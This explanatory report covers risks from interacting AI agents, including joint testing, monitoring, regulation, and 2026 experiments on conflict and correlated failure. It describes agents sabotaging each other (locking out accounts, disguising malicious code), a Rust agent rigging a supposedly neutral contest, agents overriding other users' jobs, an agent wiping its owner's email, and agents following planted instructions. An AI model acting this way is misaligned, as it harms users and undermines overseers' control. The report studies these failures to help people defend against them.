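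Another version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has a starker example, in which two countries' cyber-defence agents answer to different governments. If both wait for approval, each gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Either agent would wait if the other were switched off. When both are on, waiting is better for an agent only if it puts the chance that the other will wait above one third. The same agent may therefore wait in one setting and act in another, depending on what it expects of an agent its developer has never seen. A tester could vary those expectations with a single agent, but would still need to know which ones the agent will have once deployed. Reliable evidence that the other side will wait would be enough to make both wait, so providing it is a possible remedy.

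### Too many combinations, and nobody who sees them all

Thirty kinds of agent can form 435 pairs, 4,060 groups of three, and more than a billion groups in total. These figures count one copy of each kind, all with the same instructions. If each kind can run with ten different sets of instructions, there are 300 versions and 44,850 pairs. Giving them different tools multiplies the number again.

Each combination would also need many runs, since results vary from run to run. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. For the original 435 pairs, that is about 1.3 million runs.

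Testers of ordinary software don't try every combination either. They choose the combinations that are likely to occur or would do the most harm, but these are hard to identify when agents have different owners. A developer knows its model but usually not the instructions each customer will write or the agents each customer will deal with. A deployer knows its own instructions and records but very little about the agent on the other side. A marketplace operator may see every message between two agents but not what led either agent to send it.

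A deployer may not even realise that it is running a multi-agent system. If a company builds an agent to answer human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company is dealing with a combination that it never meant to create. Reid and colleagues warn against classifying such a deployment as one that the company fully controls. They sort deployments into three tiers:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation controls every agent, so it can test the whole group.
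- **Federated governance:** several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, and they can test together if the rules provide for it.
- **Open environments:** agents meet on the internet with no common authority, so nobody can assemble the group beforehand.

### A joint analysis of one purchasing agent

A year before the government framework, the Gradient Institute published *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a method for analysing the risks of agents under one organisation. Testing moves from simulation to a sandbox, then to a limited pilot, and finally to full use with monitoring. The agents can do more real damage with each stage, so the aim is to find failures early, while they do little harm. If the results of one stage don't match those of the stage before, the analysts should find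 out why before they go on.

A chain of cafés might use an AI agent to order coffee from three suppliers, each with its own AI sales agent. This is close to current practice. Walmart already uses Pactum's AI agents to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, although people still negotiate for the suppliers.

The analysts first diagram the system, listing every agent, who controls it, what it can do without approval and what it shares with the others. Here the purchasing agent shares the company's money with a cash-flow agent and the suppliers' stock with other buyers. The suppliers' agents belong to other companies, so the arrangement is federated if the companies have a standing agreement and open if the purchasing agent may buy from strangers.

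Next they list what could go wrong, without yet asking how likely it is. Some failures can arise inside the company. In an example from the 2025 report, an inventory agent keeps ordering stock to avoid running out, while a cash-flow agent delays the orders to save money. The inventory agent marks everything as critical. The cash-flow agent then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and sometimes runs out of stock anyway. The case is invented, but it shows why they should look for agents with conflicting targets and rules that one of them can get around.

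Other failures start outside the purchasing agent. A supplier's agent might claim to have shipped an order that it hasn't. Someone might plant instructions in a price list, and the purchasing agent might obey them or pass them on. If all three suppliers use the same model, they might all misread the same order.

The analysts then build a simulation with a model of the market, the purchasing agent exactly as it will run, and stand-ins for the suppliers' agents. They run it many times and vary the wording of the instructions, because small changes in wording can alter how a group of agents behaves. They also deliberately cut off a supplier, withhold information or make one agent malfunction, because rare failures would take too long to appear under normal conditions.

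Suppose 6 of 2,000 simulated orders go wrong, a rate of 0.3 per cent. Simulations leave things out, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate by a safety factor, which is larger the less the analysts trust the simulation. With a factor of 5, the estimate is 1.5 per cent, or six bad orders a week for a company that places 400 a week. Choosing a factor makes the analysts state their doubts as a number, but the choice is a judgement, and they could pick 5 when they should have picked 50. If a failure never appeared in the simulation, its estimated rate is zero and stays zero whatever factor they choose.

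Reading 2,000 conversations between agents to count the failures would take a long time, so the analysts may have another language model label the misunderstandings. They first have to compare its labels with people's on a sample, and do so again whenever they change the agents or their tasks.

After the company's own tests, the 2026 framework adds joint testing with the suppliers' real agents in a shared sandbox. In the framework's example, a buyer's agent sends an order with the quantity 18 and the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July, even though both agents follow the agreed format. If the café company wrote its own stand-ins for the suppliers' agents, it would probably give them its own units and date format, and every simulated order would go through.

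For this reason, Reid and colleagues propose that the agreement between the companies should define terms such as "delivery" and require joint evaluations. They also want joint red-teaming, in which testers compromise one agent to see whether the attack spreads to the others.

In the pilot, the purchasing agent places real orders with one supplier under a spending cap, and a person approves the large ones. That person may correct misunderstandings without reporting them. Those misunderstandings will matter later, when nobody is checking, so a pilot with few failures can be misleading. The analysts should count the corrections as well as the failures that got through. After the pilot, the agent goes into full use, and the company watches for both known failures and ones it hasn't thought of.

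### What the analysis would miss

An analysis like this would probably catch the misread date, the split orders and the planted instructions, because these failures recur, need only two or three agents, and show up within a few exchanges. They are also mostly small, and even a thousand wrong coffee deliveries would fall far short of a catastrophe.

The failures that could be much larger are harder to simulate. Reid and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between what analysts can evaluate beforehand and what happens in use. Real users give odd instructions and change their minds, and unknown agents have aims that nobody included in the simulation. Agents adapt to each other over weeks, but a test may last an hour, and the resources needed to simulate a group rise steeply with its size. More realistic simulations are also harder to match to a particular market or network.

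The 2025 method estimates how often something goes wrong. It deliberately leaves out severity, because the damage depends on where an organisation uses its agents, so someone else has to assess that. This division makes sense for a company with its own risk department. But the claim that failures between agents could be catastrophic is about severity, and a company could follow the method faithfully without learning how severe those failures could be.

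A company can also limit harm without predicting it. A purchasing agent that can't spend more than $5,000 a day will lose at most that much of its owner's money per day, however strangely the suppliers' agents behave. Narrow permissions, spending caps and cancellation periods work against unknown agents as well as known ones. This is a good reason to spend less on simulation and more on limits. But limits protect the company that sets them, and the harm to others can still add up. Ten thousand agents that each stay within $5,000 can together move $50 million in a day, so somebody has to monitor the total.

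Joint tests can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation for which, Anderson notes, OpenAI had deliberately disabled its monitoring systems. A laboratory that tests hundreds of capable agents together needs better containment than it would for one.

Joint analysis should find many failures that arise between a few known agents. There is little reason yet to think it would find most of the failures that occur only in a large, changing population of agents. The case for doing the analysis is therefore stronger than the case for delaying every release until it is done.

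### Staged release and monitoring

If tests before release can't cover everything, companies have to learn from use. They can release an agent in stages, so that a failure affects fewer people before anyone notices it, or release it widely and rely on monitoring to stop failures quickly.

Releasing agents in stages works well for failures that occur at a steady rate. Suppose something goes wrong in one of every 10,000 dealings between agents. A pilot with 1,000 dealings has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and a second stage with 100,000 dealings would almost certainly reveal it, with about ten cases. If each case costs $500, the company loses about $5,000 in finding the problem. Had it started with ten million dealings, it might have had a thousand cases before it reacted.

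Releasing agents in stages, like the small experiments that Gans recommends, misses failures that appear only when agents are common. If 2 per cent of the buyers in a market use agents that react to the same signal, the other buyers can absorb their orders. If 60 per cent use them, the agents may move the price enough to trigger more orders from each other. A company can complete every stage of its own release without trouble and still contribute to this failure, because it depends on the total number of such agents, which no single company controls.

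Monitoring can cover the whole market or network, but only if someone can see all of it and act in time. Agents work faster than people can review them, and reviewers who approve hundreds of requests a day start approving them by reflex. Reid and colleagues recommend limits on each reviewer's workload, automatic rules for small and reversible actions, and the authority to stop an agent or undo its actions. They also recommend inserting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewers catch. Speed matters even more between companies, because a company that has committed to an order can't cancel it without the other side's consent.

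Monitoring each agent separately has the weakness that GTG-1002 exploited, so the monitor has to compare what different agents are doing. Anderson also recommends running the monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from another model family, so that they are less likely to fail together. He warns against training agents to satisfy the monitor, because they may learn to hide bad behaviour if it still earns a high reward.

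Staged release and monitoring can't replace each other. Releasing in stages gives monitors time to notice problems, and what they find can give the company a reason to stop before the next stage. Both may be too slow for a failure that spreads in minutes and can't be undone, and the only protection then is a limit set beforehand.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to summarise those assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law lets developers choose which tests to run. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from many agents that each act lawfully, so developers can comply without looking for it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach, requiring developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents.

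The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to evaluate those models for systemic risks. The code lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems as possible sources of risk. A developer that follows it has to consider groups of agents, but doesn't have to test its agent with other developers' agents.

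None of these three sets of rules requires joint testing. They also place their main duties on the developers of large models, who know least about where their customers' agents will interact. A joint testing requirement would have to cover deployers or the operators of shared platforms, because they know which agents interact with each other.

The September memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, based on a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes measures in five areas:

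- standard identifiers for agents, and registers of models;
- evaluations and sandboxes that test how agents behave with other systems, including for conflict, collusion and hostile influence;
- continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents;
- ways to report incidents before they turn into wider failures;
- incentives through liability, insurance and the standards that large buyers set.

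Identifiers would help investigators trace an action to the company responsible. Each company's share of the harm stays low because this is difficult. Identifiers would also let agents build reputations, which would discourage cheating because an agent could not shed a bad reputation by returning under a new name. For testing, however, an identifier would have to specify the agent's version. Reid and colleagues point out that rewording an agent's instructions or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

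A shared sandbox would let companies test their agents together without revealing how they work, because the agents only need to exchange messages. The messages would still reveal some confidential information. For example, a supplier that watched the café chain's agent negotiate a thousand times would learn the highest price it accepts. Companies would probably want a neutral operator to report failures and keep the conversations private, and that operator would need funding.

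Incident reports would improve the tests. Testers could use reports of failures that companies discover internally to decide which of the 435 pairs to try first, but companies tend to keep quiet about these failures, and public databases mostly record harm that has already become known. Large buyers could require testing and reporting before any legislature does. A government department or a supermarket chain could refuse to connect its systems to a supplier's agent until they had been tested together, and could require the supplier to report what went wrong afterwards.

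## How agents with different instructions damage each other's work

In 2026, several research teams put groups of agents into shared programs, calendars and chat servers and recorded what went wrong. They found miscoordination and conflict, two of the three kinds of failure in Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy.

### How a clash of instructions escalates

Suppose two managers at one company each send an agent to the same server, one to install version A of a program and the other to install version B. Neither agent has been told about the other. The A agent installs its version, and the B agent replaces it. The A agent then reinstalls version A and adds a script that restores it whenever it is removed. The script undoes the B agent's work within seconds, which looks like an attack, so the B agent stops the script and blocks the account running it. The A agent has now lost its access and has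 good reason to think someone is deliberately working against it.

Each agent knows only its own task, so it mistakes the other's work for an obstacle. When one agent defends its work, the other sees aggression, and the conflict can escalate as it can between rival armies.

An agent can overestimate the probability of sabotage if it doesn't consider that a colleague's agent may have different instructions. Suppose it considers only two explanations for its lost work, a technical fault (95 per cent likely at the start) and sabotage (5 per cent). A saboteur would undo any piece of work 90 per cent of the time, and a fault would do so 10 per cent of the time. After three losses in a row, the probability of sabotage is 97.5 per cent. Now suppose the agent starts with 75 per cent for a fault, 20 per cent for a colleague's agent with different instructions and 5 per cent for sabotage, and that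 the colleague's agent would undo work as often as a saboteur. After the same three losses, the probability is 80 per cent that the colleague's agent is the cause and 20 per cent that it is sabotage.

These numbers are illustrative, and language models don't do this calculation. But if the damage comes from a missing explanation, one sentence telling each agent about the other might prevent it.

### Three copies of one model with incompatible instructions

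Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program in a new programming language, with a different language for each copy. At first, no copy knew about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

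All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' software, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter some other way.
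- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce most often, in 98 per cent of its 120 episodes.

That figure makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was, because it counts as truces some episodes in which one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace. This also happened with its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic concludes that a model's ability to make peace doesn't simply rise with its other abilities, and that a more capable model can also use force sooner.

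Even a truce may not give the users what they wanted. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide. But in several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents settled the question themselves by holding a contest to see which language ran the program fastest. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers handed over the program, so two of the three instructions went unfulfilled.

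Hammond and colleagues thought conflict might get worse as models became more capable. The Mythos 5 results are evidence against that, although the three agents in each episode were copies of one model. Copies reason alike, which may help them infer each other's goals and agree on how to resolve the conflict. A Claude agent and another developer's agent might find that harder. Each agent also had enough control of the shared machine to lock the others out, and no person was available to answer questions. Anthropic describes no episodes in which the agents had narrower permissions or knew about each other from the start, so we can't tell from the experiment how much those simple precautions would help.

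### Agents that share a goal

Agents can also get in each other's way when they have the same goal. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents proposed changes to the game, which took effect once an agent merged them into the main program.

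As groups grew from 10 agents to 80, the agents merged a smaller share of the changes they proposed. The share fell most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which proposed 876 and 980 changes in groups of 80 and dealt with few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Newer models merged most of their changes, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so because their agents hardly worked together, with a typical agent keeping to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still merged most of its changes. The share of changes merged is therefore a poor measure of cooperation, because 80 agents that never touch each other's files will score well on it.

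Anthropic also tried assigning teams to particular roles and putting one agent in charge as chief executive, but neither made much difference. All the games were bad, running at unplayable speeds with incomprehensible interfaces. Anthropic partly blames the models' poor taste, so the quality of the games is weak evidence of how well the agents coordinated.

Keeping agents apart works when a job divides into independent pieces. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* reports on 180 controlled experiments with models from three developers. Teams with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent at financial analysis, where different agents could study sales, costs and the market at the same time. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent at planning tasks in Minecraft, because each step changes the materials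 available for the next. Programming often has the same difficulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models writing code together did worse than one alone.

Groups may also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running on other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Researchers at Emory and Stanford also found that teams did worse than their best member, according to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026). This happened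 even when the researchers told the teams who the expert was, because the teams tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's.

### One agent for each user

Commercial agents usually serve different people, whose wishes may only partly conflict. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving a group of users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Two of them did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and the third works there. The researchers tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, though not every model in every setting, and usually ran each of their 77 scenarios 20 times.

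The scenarios belong to four settings. Researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs, and programmers try to get their changes into a product before a deadline. Patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and friends order food or book a trip together. The agents in a team could send each other messages, but the team did worse than the single agent in every setting. The results for Claude Opus 5 were as follows:

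| Setting and measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | An extra agent to direct the others |
| Release deadline: value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | A stated order of priority, with the last change dropped |
| Clinic, with each patient's details spread over several calls: share of cases handled successfully | 85% | 70% | Stricter booking instructions |
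| Group orders and trips: how often the group honoured one user's special request | About twice the team's rate | About half the single agent's rate | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

The gaps between single agents and teams vary by model. In the clinic, GPT-5.6 Sol successfully handled 93 per cent of these cases as a single agent and 57 per cent as a team. When patients gave all their details in one call, the gap shrank to four percentage points.

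The teams failed for different reasons in each setting. With the computing budget, agents did less as the group grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent when the group grew from four users to sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models interfered with each other more directly, stopping or shrinking another user's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because the score measured the total value of all finished work. A company that watched only the group's total output could therefore mistake this damage for good performance.

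In 80 per cent of the difficult clinic cases where an Opus 5 team missed a patient's deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was not the main problem. The agents often booked a later day rather than move a routine appointment. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81 per cent of the time when the agents could only read shared notes and the calendar, but 70 per cent when they could also message each other.

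Group orders often went wrong because the agent placed the order before reading the special request. It had almost always been sent the request by then, but had read it in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. The final order honoured the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the agent had read it, and 19 to 36 per cent when it hadn't.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. Putting one agent in charge helped with the computing budget, but letting only a lead agent check out did no better than rerunning a failed order. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 orders unchanged, 46 per cent came out right. That rose to 73 per cent when the agent had to read its messages before checkout. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent. But the single agent didn't have those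 instructions, so the result doesn't show that teams are better than single agents.

The comparison also gives the single agent a large advantage, because it sees every request and has nobody to negotiate with. Friends could share an agent, but two companies bargaining over a price would not. The gap measures how much worse agents do when each user has a separate one, and some of that loss may be unavoidable. The scenarios also make resources scarce by design, so the results don't show how often agents fail when there is enough for everyone.

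Many of these failures came from agents doing too little. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found a similar pattern in customer-service tests. With several agents, more runs failed through exhaustion or inaction, but there was no detectable difference in how often agents changed customers' records that they should have left alone. Inaction may be harmless in a restaurant booking, but it harms a patient who needs urgent care.

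Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, so that other researchers can run the same comparisons. Running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text a model processes, so many researchers couldn't afford to use it. Paliskara and colleagues also write that miscoordination and conflict carry a risk of catastrophe, citing Hammond and colleagues, but their own experiments measured lost computing time, late software and missed appointments in simulations.

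### Live agents under test

Simulations leave out much of what happens when agents run for days among people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, long-term memory, access to a chat server and broad control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. The team wanted to find out which failures were possible, so they didn't estimate how common they were.

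In the longest exchange, two agents wrote to each other for at least nine days. A tester had told each of them to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question, but hadn't said when to stop. They went on to design rules for coordinating agents, and one of them set up a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely. The exchange had used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, by the time Shapira and colleagues wrote their paper. The cost was small, but neither agent checked whether the exchange still served any purpose.

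The researchers got the idea from an earlier incident in which two agents appeared to be stuck in a loop and an alarmed owner shut one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

Other failures in the study also began with a person. One tester persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules stored in a document that the tester could edit, then added harmful instructions to the document. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the chat server. The tester planned this harm, which reached other agents. The agent also sent the document to another agent, which nobody had planned or asked it to do. In a test involving only one agent, a tester pressed it to delete an email. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it wiped its owner's email setup.

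Far less of the harm began with interactions between agents. In one case, a tester asked one agent to compare notes with another. The second agent mistook its own messages for those of another copy of itself and posted its source code on the chat server, but it sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

Contact between agents also prevented harm. A tester asked two agents to move a file, and one refused while the other agreed. When they later compared activities, the agent that had refused warned the other that the request looked like manipulation, and they settled on a stricter policy. Two agents can also give each other false confidence. In another test, a message claimed someone had stolen their owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the supposedly stolen account, and each took the other's agreement as further support.

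### What a person can prevent or repair

In ordinary commercial use, a person can often stop an agent and restore what it has damaged. The owner in *Agents of Chaos* reinstalled the email software by hand. After a tester pressed an agent into promising to leave the chat server, the same owner reversed the promise with one message. Software teams keep earlier versions of their code, so they could undo most of the damage to the program in Anthropic's conflict experiment. But they could not recover the hours when the program was out of service, or take back an email that an agent had already sent.

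People also have to notice the problem in time. In a study of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic found that people make about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The choice of programming language in the conflict experiment was a planning decision, and a manager who saw all three instructions could have settled it quickly. The sabotage happened while the agents were carrying out their plans, which people mostly leave to them. Checking for incompatible instructions before the agents start is therefore likely to work better than watching for conflict while they work.

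That kind of check is easiest inside one company, where the worst sabotage is also most likely. An agent can lock another out only if it has enough control over a machine they share, and a company can withhold that control. Agents from different companies mostly interact through messages and orders, but they can still waste each other's time, cancel each other's bookings or use up a shared resource, and no manager has authority over them all. A platform that connects them can sometimes help, as the rule about reading messages before checkout did.

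Infobae reports that Tsedal Neeley of Harvard Business School told CNBC that the problems of agent teams are mostly management problems. The clinic results support her view, since better instructions removed most of the failures. The game-building experiment is evidence against it, because putting one agent in charge made little difference.

All three studies support the premise that groups of agents fail in ways that single-agent tests miss. Opus 5 did much better alone than in a team, and testing a single agent would not have revealed the conflict over the program. The studies provide much less evidence about how often this happens in business. Anthropic says it saw the behaviour behind its conflict experiment in real use, but doesn't say how often it occurred or what damage it did. In the experiments described here, the agents that dealt with each other ran on the same model, so how agents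 from rival developers would treat each other remains largely untested.

None of the three studies recorded harm close to a catastrophe. The real incidents that Anderson reviews did more damage, and they involved cooperating agents. For a conflict to do comparable harm, the agents would need to control something people can't quickly restore, such as a power grid or a hospital's live systems, and damage it before anyone could step in. The locked accounts and disguised code in Anthropic's experiment would be much more dangerous in such systems, even if the agents resolved their conflict two hours later.

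## How one error spreads or repeats across many agents

The worst conflicts in Anthropic's experiments involved three agents and one program, but a failure could reach thousands of agents. A market full of purchasing agents illustrates three ways this could happen.

- **Correlated failure:** many agents fail at once from a shared cause. Every agent that runs on a certain model misreads the same date in a popular price list.
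- **Contagion:** a failure passes from one agent to the next, producing a cascade. One agent wrongly records that a supplier is bankrupt and tells other companies' agents, which tell more.
- **Feedback:** agents react to the effects of one another's reactions. They order extra stock because supplies look short, which makes supplies shorter, so they order more.

Using a variety of models limits correlated failure, and checking the messages agents send each other limits contagion. Neither does much to prevent feedback loops, because every agent in the loop may be working correctly.

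### The mathematics of correlated failure

Suppose each of *n* agents does one task a day and fails at it with probability *p*. The expected number of failures is *np*, whether or not the agents tend to fail together. Let *r* be the correlation between any two agents' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. The variance of the number of failures is

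*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

Each agent adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each ordered pair of agents adds another *rp*(1 − *p*). There are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs, or nearly a million for 1,000 agents, so even a small correlation has a large effect on the variance.

If 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, an average of 10 will fail each day. The standard deviation, which measures how far the daily number typically strays from that average, depends on *r*, the correlation between any two agents' failures. It is about 3 when *r* is 0, and nearly every day has fewer than 20 failures. It rises to about 32 when *r* is 0.1.

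The formula does not give the size of the worst day. Two very different patterns have an average of 10 failures, a correlation of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 32:

- About 110 agents fail on one day in eleven, and none fail on the other days.
- About 9 agents fail on an ordinary day, and all 1,000 fail on one day in a thousand.

People who could repair 150 agents a day would always cope with the first pattern, but the second would eventually overwhelm them. A 100-day pilot would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the bad day, in which case the agents would appear to fail independently.

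Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that whole groups of models can fail together more often than the correlation between pairs suggests. He gave 67 language models the same 330 mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to pairs of them predicted that all 67 would fail together on about 2 per cent of the problems, but they did so on 5.2 per cent. That was only 17 problems, so the size of the excess is uncertain.

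Correlation makes failures more likely to happen at the same time, without changing their total number over a long period. This matters when failures do more harm together than they would spread out. A bank's staff can fix 1,000 failed payments if ten fail each day, but if all 1,000 fail in one afternoon, some of the businesses waiting for the money may be unable to pay their own bills.

### How alike different developers' models are

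Using models from several developers may not prevent correlated failure. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of questions, where random choice would give 33 per cent. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

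These rates of agreement can't serve as *r* in the formula. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, points out that agreement also depends on how tempting the wrong answers are.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly models' errors correlate by having the models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

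The factor in square brackets in the variance formula also shows how many independent judges a panel is worth:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

At a correlation of 0.56, three judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and even a thousand would be equivalent to only 1.8. Hossain and colleagues also tested a panel of ten judges made from five smaller, publicly downloadable models. Those judges had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

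Pairs of one leading model and one smaller model had a correlation of only 0.07. A company could therefore get much more variety by mixing the two kinds, but the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so it would replace a few shared errors with a larger number of separate ones. That can still be worthwhile if the smaller model only checks the leading model's work and a person looks into their disagreements.

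Other estimates vary widely with the task and the models:

- Chen found average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 models on two sets of questions.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.77 for forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives 0.59 between different small models estimating quantities, and 0.91 between two answers from the same model.
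- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, although the other models in the study had correlations above 0.85 with each other.

Using different models reduces correlated failure, but nobody can assume in advance by how much. A company also cannot count on a vote among models to remove the errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

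All these tests gave every model the same questions, but a thousand companies' agents mostly do different work, so their failures are probably close to independent on an ordinary day. The measured correlations matter when many agents receive the same input, such as a news report, a software update or a popular web page. Anderson warns in particular that one misleading feature of a shared website or code repository could affect every agent that reads it. Real failures may therefore look more like the second pattern, with few failures on most days and very many on a rare day.

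Kim and colleagues simulated one case where many companies do give their models the same input. Twenty firms ranked the same job applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none. Some of that agreement may be justified, since human recruiters would also agree on many unsuitable applicants. But if one model wrongly rejects a suitable applicant, other firms' models are likely to make the same mistake, and no firm could discover this from its own records.

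Sharing a model also has an advantage, because the developer can repair every copy once it finds a fault, while fifty different models would have fifty sets of faults to find. Sharing is most dangerous when a fault does its damage before the developer can send out a repair.

### Agents that make the same choice

Copies of one model can also make the same choice even when many others would work. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents running on one model started work at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work on the program, and give it any name, but 18 chose the same one.

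In another experiment, agents wrote short stories without being given a subject, and several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could have talked to one another and divided up the work, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

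When several agents choose the same branch name, the problem is easy to fix. The same tendency could do more harm if they were choosing which supplier to use, which asset to sell or when to stop cooperating. Anthropic observed a game in which agents did best by cooperating over many rounds. The agents settled on the same strategy and all stopped cooperating at once, which sharply reduced their total reward.

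Copies of a model may also fail to correct each other in discussion. In an Anthropic test where agents held different facts, groups of four agents running on most of the models tended to settle on what they all knew at the start. A user who saw four agents agree might think there were four reasons to trust the answer, even though all the agents were relying on the same incomplete facts.

The 30 agents in the game experiment started together with the same task, which favours identical choices. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and instructions and won't all run on Claude. It still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would, and the forecasting result in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is some evidence for that.

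### When a failure keeps spreading

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, *R*, for the average number of people whom one infected person infects. For agents, *R* is the number of others that an affected agent reaches, multiplied by the probability that each takes on the failure. If an agent reaches 20 others, *R* is 20 times that probability.

- **If 4 per cent take on the failure**, *R* is 0.8. The first agent affects 0.8 others on average, they affect 0.64 more, and so on. The whole outbreak averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.
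- **If 6 per cent take it on**, *R* is 1.2. About two-thirds of outbreaks still die out by chance. The rest keep growing until the failure runs out of new agents to affect or someone stops it.

With *R* at 1.2, the fortieth round of an outbreak would add almost 1,500 agents on average. People would have over a month to notice if each round took a day, but only 40 minutes if each took a minute.

Small changes have large effects near the threshold. Limiting each agent to 15 contacts would lower *R* from 1.2 to 0.9, and the average outbreak would involve ten agents. Agents that pass every safety test could also become dangerous after an update that only lets them contact more agents. A developer can estimate the 6 per cent chance of transmission by testing two agents together, but the figure of 20 contacts depends on how customers connect them.

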